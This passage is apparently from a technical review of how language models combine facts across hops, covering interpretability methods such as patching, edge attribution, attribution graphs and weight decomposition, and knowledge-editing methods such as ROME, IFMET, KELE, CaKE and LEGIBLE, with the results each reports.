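To find out why models fail to combine facts they know, Yao and colleagues divided their queries into three groups. In the correct group, the model answered both single questions and the combined one. In the inconsistent group, it failed the combined question but could use the second fact when another question led to the same bridge. In the incorrect group, it failed every such question. They then used Patchscopes to look for each intermediate result. The table gives the share of queries in which they found it in Llama:

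| Result and position | Correct | Inconsistent | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, at the end of the description | 63% | 75% | 49% |
| Bridge, at the last token | 68% | 60% | 18% |
| Second relation, at the last token | 67% | 49% | 28% |
| Answer, at the last token | 57% | 23% | 18% |

In the incorrect group, the bridge rarely reached the last token. When it did, it first appeared at about layer 21, compared with layer 13 in the correct group, so few layers remained for the second hop. In the inconsistent group, the bridge usually reached the last token, but the answer still did not follow. Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak to trigger the second hop. The table does not measure signal strength, though, and in Llama the relation was also missing more often than in the correct group. The explanation fits Qwen better, because in that model the relation was present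 in about 75% of cases in both groups.

The repairs support this diagnosis. Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues introduced, takes a vector from a later layer and puts it back at the same position in an earlier one. The model then processes the vector again, with access to facts that only the earlier layers may hold. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the queries that models had answered wrongly even though they had learned both facts. Biran and colleagues counted a query as corrected if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. They call back-patching "not a practical inference method" because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

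Cross-position patching instead copies the vector from the end of the description to the last token, a transfer that attention failed to make. Yao and colleagues found that it usually worked better in the incorrect group, where the bridge had not reached the last token, while back-patching worked better in the inconsistent group, where the bridge had reached it. On two-step questions that Ghandeharioun and colleagues constructed, rerouting with Patchscopes reached 50% accuracy, compared with 36% for chain of thought and 20% for answering directly.

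A model can also fail after reaching the right answer in an earlier layer. When Yao and colleagues asked for the country of the creator of *Hamlet*, the model favoured "England" at around layer 27 but finally answered "Denmark", where the play is set. A competing association had replaced the correct answer.

### Supplying the bridge from outside

An earlier repair skips the first hop altogether. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, worked with two GPT-2 models and prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". They added the missing bridge, "The Great Barrier Reef", directly to the attention output of one layer:

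a′(l) = a(l) + τb

The vector b is the sum of the rows of U for the tokens in the name, and τ sets the strength. This is roughly the logit lens in reverse, since it turns words into a vector the model can use.

With the best layer and strength for each model and dataset, injection raised the probability of the right next token by 45% to 424% on average. The largest gain was small in absolute terms, because the average probability on those prompts had been only 0.00086. In one case, injecting "Mount Everest" into a prompt about the location of the world's highest peak raised the probability of "Himalayan" from 3.4% to 22.6%. Injecting random common words mostly lowered the probability of the right answer, so the content of the injection mattered. But the user has to work out the first hop to know which bridge to inject.

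### Why the position of an edited fact matters

The two-hop route helps explain why fact edits fail to carry over to two-hop questions. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, ROME edited layer 5. If the edited fact is the first hop, its subject is named in the prompt, and the subject's key reaches layer 5 in time. If the edited fact is the second hop, its subject appears only as a bridge entity, often after layer 5, and the later layers still hold the old fact. In Thibodeau's question about the lead actress of a film, the edited fact was the second hop.

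An editor that works on later layers should have the opposite problem. WISE keeps its edits in a second copy of a later MLP's weights, which takes over when the input resembles an edited fact. By then, the model may already have finished a first hop with the old information. Yao and colleagues compared the accuracy of both methods on two-hop questions:

| Method and model | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
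|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama | 17% | 8% |
| ROME, Qwen | 11% | 8% |
| WISE, Llama | 50% | 67% |
| WISE, Qwen | 8% | 34% |

The differences go in the predicted direction, but ROME did badly with the new fact in either position, so the order of the layers explains only part of its failure. CaKE's editing method therefore trains all layers on questions that use the new fact in both positions.

### Parallel routes, shortcuts and larger models

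The three-stage account comes from two-hop questions, and longer ones fit it less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and found the expected order in two-hop questions. But in four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer became readable before the first bridge did. On average, the answer was readable at the last token from about layer 4, and the bridge was readable at the subject from about layer 6.

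Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in later layers selects among them. An answer that Patchscopes finds at layer 4 may come partly from the layers that run after the patch, so they also tested whether the early activations mattered. In GPT-J, corrupting early activations at the last tokens hurt the answer more than corrupting those at the subject. In Llama, the stronger model, the same corruption at the last tokens hurt much less. Early recall may therefore be a second route that matters most when the step-by-step route is weak.

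Even a single hop may not follow a continuous path through the layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) used patching to find the smallest set of layers that an entity's vector must pass through before the model can recall a fact about it. These sets were often small, with gaps between the layers. "Early, middle and later" therefore describes an average over many questions, and an editor cannot assume every fact passes through the same layers.

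A model can also reach the right answer without any bridge. It may answer "United States" when asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born because it has often seen the two names together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. An edit to the first fact could leave the association between these two intact. Yao and colleagues tested this on questions that Llama could answer even without the first relation. After they edited the first hop, about 65% of the answers changed to the correct new one, so many of the apparent shortcuts had in fact involved the bridge.

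Judging by their answers, recent large models are much better at latent reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without writing any steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These scores don't show whether a model reasons step by step or uses several parallel routes, but some evidence suggests that intermediate results still play a part. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which identifies representations that a model is ready to put into words. They reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these representations carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning and feed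 into many different later computations.

Smaller models can fail even when they do not have to recall anything. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt stated three people's birth years and which other people were born in the same years. The model had to find the right match and give the year. None of the 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing.

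A model's training data also affects which facts it can combine. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a transformer from scratch on symbolic data. The model handled new combinations only when the second hop resembled those in its training data, even though it had learned both facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related limit in Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o after fine-tuning on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had already learned. Combining an edited fact with an old one resembles this easier case, while combining two edited facts resembles the harder one.

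## Mapping which components carry the computation

Someone who wants to edit the weights has to know which components put "United Kingdom" in the residual stream and which later ones will use it. Finding it there doesn't show which components these are, so researchers score the connections between components and keep the most important ones, which together they call a circuit.

### The model as a graph

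Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of the components before it. This lets researchers draw a transformer as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers.

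An edge is more specific than a node. If a head copies "United Kingdom" to the last token, every later layer receives it, but perhaps only one MLP uses it to look up "London". Researchers test that edge by patching only what the head sends to that MLP.

Early work on facts tested edges one at a time. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), several researchers who later developed CaKE removed edges from a GPT-2 model and kept those the model needed to recall a fact, such as the official language of France. Less than a tenth of the graph could preserve over 70% of the model's performance. But each test requires another run of the model, and larger models have far more edges.

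### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. It compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one that should produce a different answer. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

EAP(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · g(v)

Here z(u) is the output of u on the clean prompt and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted one. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and g(v) is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v, measured on the clean prompt. The first factor measures how much the signal on the edge would change, and the second measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input of v. Their product estimates how much patching the edge would raise the loss. The same calculation can score whole components instead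 of edges, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

The estimate assumes that the slope at the clean prompt holds all the way to the corrupted one, so it can be badly wrong when the slope changes in between. Suppose the model's score for the right answer is min(1, x), where x is the value the edge carries. On the clean prompt x is 2, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the loss, which is the negative of the score, rises by 1. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so EAP gives the edge (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and would discard it, even though the whole answer depends on it. Something similar happens in an attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token, because a small change in its input hardly affects its output.

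Hanna and colleagues fix this by averaging gradients along the way from one prompt to the other. Their version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), is

EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σ g(v, k), for k = 1 to m

where g(v, k) is the same gradient measured on a blend of the two prompts, e′ + (k/m)(e − e′). The vectors e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, which means the vectors that enter the first layer.

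In the small example, we can divide the path from 0 to 2 into four equal steps and take the slope at the middle of each, where x is 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The slopes of the loss there are −1, −1, 0 and 0, which average −0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, −2, gives the true effect, 1. The formula above instead takes the slope at the end of each step. With five steps, the number Hanna and colleagues chose, it gives 0.8. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because their error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation.

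In a real model, the score remains an estimate however many steps one takes, because blending changes the whole prompt at once while patching changes a single edge. Another method blends the nodes' outputs instead, but Hanna and colleagues found that it was slower and did about equally well.

EAP-IG can also use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its loss, which EAP can't. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved, so it works for any task. On the clean prompt, EAP would be comparing the model with itself, so the divergence and its gradient would be zero and every edge would score zero. On the blended prompts that EAP-IG uses, the gradient is generally not zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that researchers usually judge a finished circuit by this same divergence, so scoring edges with it optimizes for the measure they will later use to test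 the circuit.

### The corrupted prompt and the cut-off

Hanna and colleagues use a grammar task that pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which changes the correct verb from "are" to "is". *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* uses a two-hop question about the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos, the Portuguese football coach, is a citizen. The corrupted version replaces Santos with Lionel Messi, which changes the person, the country and the head of state but keeps the two relations the same.

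The words for both relations come before the name, and GPT-style models don't attend to later tokens, so the activations at those words are identical in the two prompts and the first factor of the score is zero there. The resulting circuit will show how the model handles Santos and Portugal, but will largely miss how it represents that the question is about a head of state. To change the operation, an editor needs a second pair of prompts that differ in the relation, for example with "capital" in place of "head of state".

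*Beyond Patching* points out that all these versions of EAP need the two prompts to be aligned. This is easy for a short template but much harder for a page of written reasoning, where changing one premise can change the wording and length of every step after it.

Nearly every edge gets a nonzero score, so researchers also have to decide how many edges to include in the circuit. They normally rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, since an edge that suppresses the right answer is also part of the computation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* keeps a fixed number of edges for each model, from 4,000 in GPT-2 Large to 10,000 in GPT-2 XL. Hanna and colleagues instead tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if none of those passed their test. They built each circuit with a greedy search, because taking the edges with the highest scores gave worse results.

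Two of the editing methods covered in later sections rely on such maps. MCircKE trains only the modules in a traced circuit, and REdit, by Lei and colleagues, uses distances between the circuits of different reasoning patterns.

### Testing whether a circuit is faithful

A circuit is faithful if it does the job without help from the rest of the model. To test this, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but send corrupted activations along every edge outside the circuit. Each node v then receives

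Σ [i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u)]

summed over all the nodes u that feed into it, where i is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. If c is the circuit's performance, and b and b′ are the performance of the whole model on the clean and corrupted prompts, then

faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

In the grammar task, performance is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that do not. If the whole model scores 0.8 on the clean prompt and −0.6 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 0.66 has a faithfulness of (0.66 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.9. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

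On six simple tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and circuits based on real patching were sometimes more faithful than both. Earlier studies had judged the methods by how much their circuits overlapped with ones researchers had found by hand. Overlap turned out to be a poor measure of faithfulness, because both methods found mostly the right nodes even where EAP's circuits were less faithful.

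Even a high score on this test shows only that the circuit is enough to produce the answer, not that the model needs it. If an editor changes a head in the circuit, a backup head outside it may still supply the old country.

### Graphs built from learned features

Heads and MLPs are also large units. The MLP that helps a model get from Dallas to Texas takes part in thousands of other computations, and a graph with one node for the whole MLP can't separate them. Anthropic (2025) introduced a finer map, the attribution graph, whose nodes are features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to something recognizable, such as mentions of Texas.

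To get the features, the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It has many more units than the MLPs, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any token, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model.

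The replacement isn't exact, so for each prompt the researchers add an error term at every layer and position to correct what the transcoder got wrong. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, from the real model's run. With the error terms and attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a weight. The researchers draw these influences as edges, remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

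A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The two paths meet at features that favour "Austin". Alongside this two-hop route, the graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

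The researchers tested the middle step in the real model by switching off the Texas features and switching on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". These results are good evidence that the later steps look up the capital of whatever place the intermediate features represent. The method resembles the entity patching of Yao and colleagues, but it changes a few features with known meanings instead of a whole vector.

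Attribution graphs have several weaknesses as maps for editing. Their error terms make the output match the real model's on the prompt being analyzed, but nobody knows what these terms represent, and a path can't be traced past one. Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph can show that information about Texas moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why attention moved it. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, this transfer was often the step that failed.

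Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the Dallas graph doesn't show whether the model uses the same features for Mathews and London. The researchers reported that they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers from five organizations have since replicated and extended the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who introduce those results, compare the work to biology, where scientists also study mechanisms that nobody designed.

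The most serious difficulty is that the features belong to the transcoder, not to the original model. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Even when the two agree, they may compute the token differently. Someone who finds the feature for Texas still has to work out which of the original model's weights to change.

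### Splitting the weights themselves

A newer approach avoids the second network by dividing the model's own weight matrices into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part is a rank-one matrix that outputs the vector u, scaled by the incoming vector's component in the direction v. ROME adds one such matrix to a layer, while the decomposition is meant to find those the layer already learned in training.

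Many different sums give the same W, so the method, called VPD, needs a way to choose among them. It trains a separate network to estimate which parts the model needs at each token, and favors using as few as possible. It then removes some or all of the other parts and penalizes any change in the output. Some removals are random, and others come from a search for the combination that changes the output most. Without such a strict test, a decomposition could have a separate part for each training example, which would reproduce every output without explaining the computation.

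Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 working components. The model needed about 205 of them at a typical token. Many had recognizable functions. For example, two components help the model close an angle bracket. In one example, removing the first lowered the probability of ">" from 55% to 16%, and removing the second instead lowered it to 24%. Removing both lowered it to 5% and shifted the model towards other closing symbols.

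They also made an edit by hand. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon with "o", as in ":o". Colons have many other uses, so the edit could not simply attach "o" to the colon. They found several parts in one MLP that responded to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. In one of these parts, they kept v and replaced u:

W′ = W − (u + αo)vᵀ

Here o is a unit vector in the direction that favours the token "o", and α sets the strength. This part's reading along v is negative at an emoticon, so the minus sign cancels the negative.

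The edit worked, but not as well as ordinary training. A LoRA trained on 947 examples got a better trade-off between producing "o" and leaving other predictions alone. A LoRA trained on only ten examples did better on the tokens around the emoticons and worse on the rest of the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment very preliminary and say they picked a favourable task. The edit also changed a single prediction, with no chain of intermediate results.

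Still, the approach has several advantages over attribution graphs for editing. Changing a part permanently changes the real model. Because the set of parts is the same for every prompt, an editor can search a large body of text for other places where the model depends on a part before changing it. The direction v also comes from what the model responds to, whereas ROME has to build its key from the tokens of a name. Nobody has shown that a larger model has a part that detects "is a British citizen" however the prompt describes the person, but such a part would let an editor avoid much of ROME's trouble with descriptions.

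VPD also applies to attention weights, where many of the parts it found extend over several heads. A graph with one node per head would obscure this. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger model, GPT-2 small, after splitting each of its 72 weight matrices into 6,144 parts. The test used sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found heads that turn the model away from the repeated name. Removing one pair of parts from the weights that control attention substantially suppressed this pattern. An editor could use such a cut to change where information goes, which attribution graphs with fixed attention do not explain.

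The decompositions are still rough. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that their method rated as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training. With enough searching, they could also find combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal severely degraded the output. They traced connections between parts, but the traces show only how strongly one part influenced another. One can't calculate the model's answer from them, so they do not fully describe the algorithm.

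### The return to neurons

The architecture already divides an MLP into neurons. Each neuron's activation is one entry in the list of numbers between the MLP's two matrices. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector, a column of the second matrix, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Most researchers had given up on neurons as units because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so they trained transcoders and similar tools.

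In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The essay is informal, and Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many of the weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

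A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of a 35-billion-parameter model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A map of one computation may therefore include more neurons as models improve, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

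For editing, a neuron's output matters more than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron has one clear function, but changing it to correct an answer about the Gospel would also affect answers about the program.

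Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can read how the model recalls it, but an editor can't expect to find one neuron that holds it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to examine models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* found the same for ROME edits.

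Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer have a complete account of models as their main goal, although the parts of models have become easier to read. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced that Anthropic's team would concentrate on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, because complete explanations had proved difficult and the team needed to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Editors will therefore have more latent reasoning to deal with, and may have fewer full maps than they once hoped.

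### What an editor still lacks

A trace describes the model before the edit. For the question about the capital of Mathews's country, it would show how the model gets to "Washington, D.C." The model does not yet follow the path the editor wants on that prompt, through the United Kingdom to London. Tracing a question about a British player would show how the model gets from the United Kingdom to London, but the editor would still have to make the model connect Mathews to the United Kingdom early enough for the later steps to use that connection.

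An editor who knows where a computation takes place must also work out what to write there. Bushnaq and colleagues could choose a new direction for their emoticon edit because the model's final matrix contains a direction for every output token. There is no comparable list of directions for operations like looking up a capital, or for rules of inference. Tracing was already a poor guide to the best layer for ROME edits, even though the editor knew the target answer.

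Finally, the editor needs to know what else depends on the parts in the circuit, and a circuit from one pair of prompts doesn't contain that information. Neurons are available in models of any size, but they cover only the MLPs, not the attention that moves a bridge entity to where it is used. The decompositions described here include attention, but GPT-2 small, the larger of the two models decomposed, has only about 124 million parameters. The Llama and Qwen models in the two-hop experiments have more than fifty times as many.

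## Writing an intermediate fact so that later steps can use it

An edited model can name London as the capital of Eddie Mathews's country only if the residual stream contains something its later layers can use to look up a capital. Researchers disagree about what an edit should write there. Some write the new fact into more layers, some train the model on exercises that use the fact, and one recent method copies the model's own representation of the new country.

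All these methods change a value that the model passes from one step to the next, but they don't change the steps themselves. The model still goes from a person to a country and from the country to its capital. If a model looked up the largest city instead of the capital, none of these edits would correct that error.

### Editing early and late layers

In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used PMET, a successor of MEMIT, to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The edited model answered 64% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 3% when it was the second. In their example, after an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain, the model gives Hartford as Spain's capital but still gives Madrid as the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

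The logit lens suggested a reason. At the last token of a two-hop prompt, the bridge entity was most readable at layers 15 to 17 and the answer at layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge in the MLP outputs of layers 17 to 21 also made those outputs favour the answer less. The second hop therefore seems to recall its fact from these later MLPs, which PMET had not edited.

Their method, IFMET, edits both early and late layers. The first stage is an ordinary PMET edit with a prompt that names the subject. For the second stage, IFMET looks up a fact that leads to the subject and builds a two-hop prompt from it. For Mathews, this could be "The batter on the first cover of *Sports Illustrated* is a citizen of". It searches for the vector that would make the model continue with "United Kingdom" and writes it into layers 16 to 20 at the last token. In both stages, the change Δ to an MLP's second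 matrix W is the one that minimizes

λ‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖²

The columns of K are the keys of the edited facts, and the columns of V are the values they should return. K₀ holds keys from ordinary text, whose values should stay the same, and λ sets how much weight these keys get.

When the edited fact came last in the chain, IFMET answered 33% of questions correctly, compared with 7% for PMET alone, and gave the old answer to 24% instead of 42%. Both the later layers and the two-hop prompt mattered. On a smaller test set, PMET scored 16% and IFMET 28%, while editing the later layers with the ordinary prompt scored 18% and editing the early layers with the two-hop prompt scored 15%. The extra editing also reduced the share of neighbouring facts that survived from 79% to 70%.

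The second stage still trains the model to produce the new object at the end of a prompt. IFMET relies on the first stage for questions that continue from that object, such as the one about the capital.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, choose the layers by scoring individual neurons. They call a neuron a value neuron if its contribution v to the residual stream h makes the answer w more probable:

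I(v) = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

Other neurons, called query neurons, may contribute little to the answer directly but help activate value neurons in later layers. A query neuron's score is the inner product of its output and the vector to which the value neuron responds. In GPT-J, switching off the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 cut performance by 46%, and switching off those in layer 18 cut it by 62%. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 dropped from 77 to 17.

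ACE adds up the scores in each layer and uses PMET to change the MLPs of the highest-ranking layers, rather than editing these neurons individually. On questions from MQuAKE that the unedited models could answer, it reached 46% with GPT-J and 58% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 37% and 21% for PMET. The test prompts included examples of written reasoning, so a model could write down the new bridge before using it. The results therefore provide little evidence about latent reasoning.

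It is also unclear how much the neuron scores contributed on GPT-J. The analysis places that model's query neurons in layers 16 to 18, but the experimental settings list layers 3 to 8, which PMET already edits. With those settings, ACE is much like IFMET with a later second stage. The evidence for choosing layers by score is better on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on that model fell from 58% to 45% when Yang and colleagues skipped the three top query layers, and to 35% when they skipped the two top value layers.

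### Removing what is left of the old fact

An edited model that answers "Washington, D.C." may still have the old citizenship in its weights, as *One Mask to Rule Them All* found for ROME edits. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, tested whether such remnants affect multi-hop answers. They gave the edited model the edit prompt and measured how strongly it still favoured the old object o:

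retain score = (D(o) − μ) / σ

D(o) is the old object's logit, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits. After ROME edits to GPT-J, higher scores were associated with more old answers to multi-hop questions and fewer correct ones.

Their method, KELE, adds a penalty to ROME's search for the new value:

max(0, D(o) − D(k))

where D(k) is the k-th highest logit. The penalty pushes the old object down the ranking only until it reaches k-th place, because suppressing it further could damage the model. On MQuAKE, averaged over three styles of prompt, KELE raised GPT-J's accuracy from ROME's 15% to 24% and reduced old answers from 18% to 13%.

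Erasure may not account for the whole gain, because KELE edited layer 12 while ROME kept its original settings. Within KELE, stronger erasure reduced the number of old answers, but beyond a certain point it stopped increasing the number of correct ones. Suppressing "United States" does not by itself make "United Kingdom" available to the next step.

### Practising with invented tasks

Yao and colleagues had traced many two-hop failures to a bridge that reached the last token too late or too weakly. Their editing method, CaKE, therefore leaves the choice of layers to training and gives the model practice in using the new fact. For each edit, another language model writes plain statements of the fact and fills in templates for two kinds of exercise. Applied to Mathews, they would look like this:

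- Mathews wears green clothes, and two other people wear red and blue. Of which country is the person in green a citizen?
- A book mentions the United Kingdom on page 6 and China on page 72. On which page does it mention the country of which Mathews is a citizen?

In the clothes exercise, the new fact is the second hop, because the model must first get from the colour to Mathews. In the book exercise, the fact is the first hop, and the model must continue from the United Kingdom to a page number. Yao and colleagues made up the colours and page numbers so the exercises would not reveal real facts that the tests ask about, such as the capital of the United Kingdom. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA in all layers to produce the right answers.

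The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B on MQuAKE-CF, the part of the benchmark with invented changes:

| Method | Single facts in the chain | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% |
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| IFMET, re-implemented | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| LoRA on plain facts | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% |

In the Mathews case, the model answered "London" after CaKE, "Moscow" after MEMIT and "Birmingham" after AlphaEdit. CaKE also helped with three-hop and four-hop questions, although its exercises have only two hops.

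Much of CaKE's advantage over LoRA may have come from learning the single facts more reliably. The LoRA model got only 66% of them right, so some of its multi-hop errors must come from not having learned the facts. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both methods got about 93% of the single facts right, and CaKE's lead on multi-hop questions shrank from 30 points to 12 (65.4% against 53.2%). Shi later gave the fine-tuning baseline six paraphrases of each fact and the same training schedule as CaKE. This baseline scored 71% on two-hop questions with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 75% for CaKE.

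### Where the second hop reads its bridge

A model has the "two-hop curse" when it can state a new fact but can't combine it with another. The name comes from an earlier version of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. In November 2026, Shi argued that the curse is mostly not a failure of reasoning. On this view, fine-tuning teaches the model to say "United Kingdom" but doesn't put the United Kingdom where the second hop reads the country.

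To find out where that is, Shi ran an injection experiment on unedited models. For example, the question might be about the capital of "the country of citizenship of Mathews". In a separate run, the experimenter gives the model the sentence "This is about the United States" and saves its activation at the last token of the country's name. The experimenter then runs the question and, at a single layer, replaces the activation at the end of the description with the saved one. If the second hop uses this activation, the model should answer "Washington, D.C."

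Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, answered 6% of such questions correctly without help. Injection at the best of layers 2 to 10 raised this to 20%, while injection at late layers had little effect. Naming the country in the question gave only 34%, because the model did not know some of the capitals and other second facts tested. Early injection also helped Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and in Qwen3-8B it worked almost as well as naming the entity.

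The injection shows when the bridge has to be in place, but not how long the model keeps using it. To measure this, Shi took chains that the model answered correctly and blocked all later tokens from attending to the bridge position, from a chosen layer onward. In Qwen2.5-7B, 86% of the answers stayed correct when the block began at layer 22, and 99% did when it began at layer 24. Shi calls the layers in which the model uses the bridge the reading window, which runs from about layer 2 to layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B.

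Next, Shi measured what fine-tuning had written inside the window. If h is the activation at the bridge in the edited model and e is the unedited model's activation for the new entity, the distance between them is

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

For example, if e is (3, 4) and h is (3, 2), the squared difference is 4 and the squared length of e is 25, so the distance is 0.16. At layer 24, the median distance was 0.70 before any edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. Training on the new fact moved the bridge slightly further from the new entity. The bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions after fine-tuning and 37% after CaKE.

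The wrong answers fit this explanation. After an edit that made Portugal the country where gelato originated, the model still gave Rome as that country's capital under both methods, continuing from the old bridge, Italy. After an edit that made England the country where the band The Fireballs originated, the model answered "England" under both methods when asked for that country's head of state, stopping at the new bridge.

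### Copying the model's own representation

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning. The complete loss is

L = L(LM) + w · (L(read) + L(keep))

L(LM) is the usual language-modelling loss on the edit sentence and its paraphrases. This loss teaches the model to state the new fact. The weight w is 3.

L(read) is the distance defined above, measured at one layer t and averaged over several descriptions of the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Mathews" and "Mathews's country of citizenship". The target e is the unedited model's activation at layer t for the input "This is about the United Kingdom". Training changes the weights until the description of Mathews's country produces nearly the same activation as the name of the new country.

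L(keep) discourages changes to other people's citizenships. For three other subjects of the same relation, such as Hank Aaron, it penalizes any change in the activation at the end of "the country of citizenship of Hank Aaron". The penalty is the squared change divided by the squared length of the original activation.

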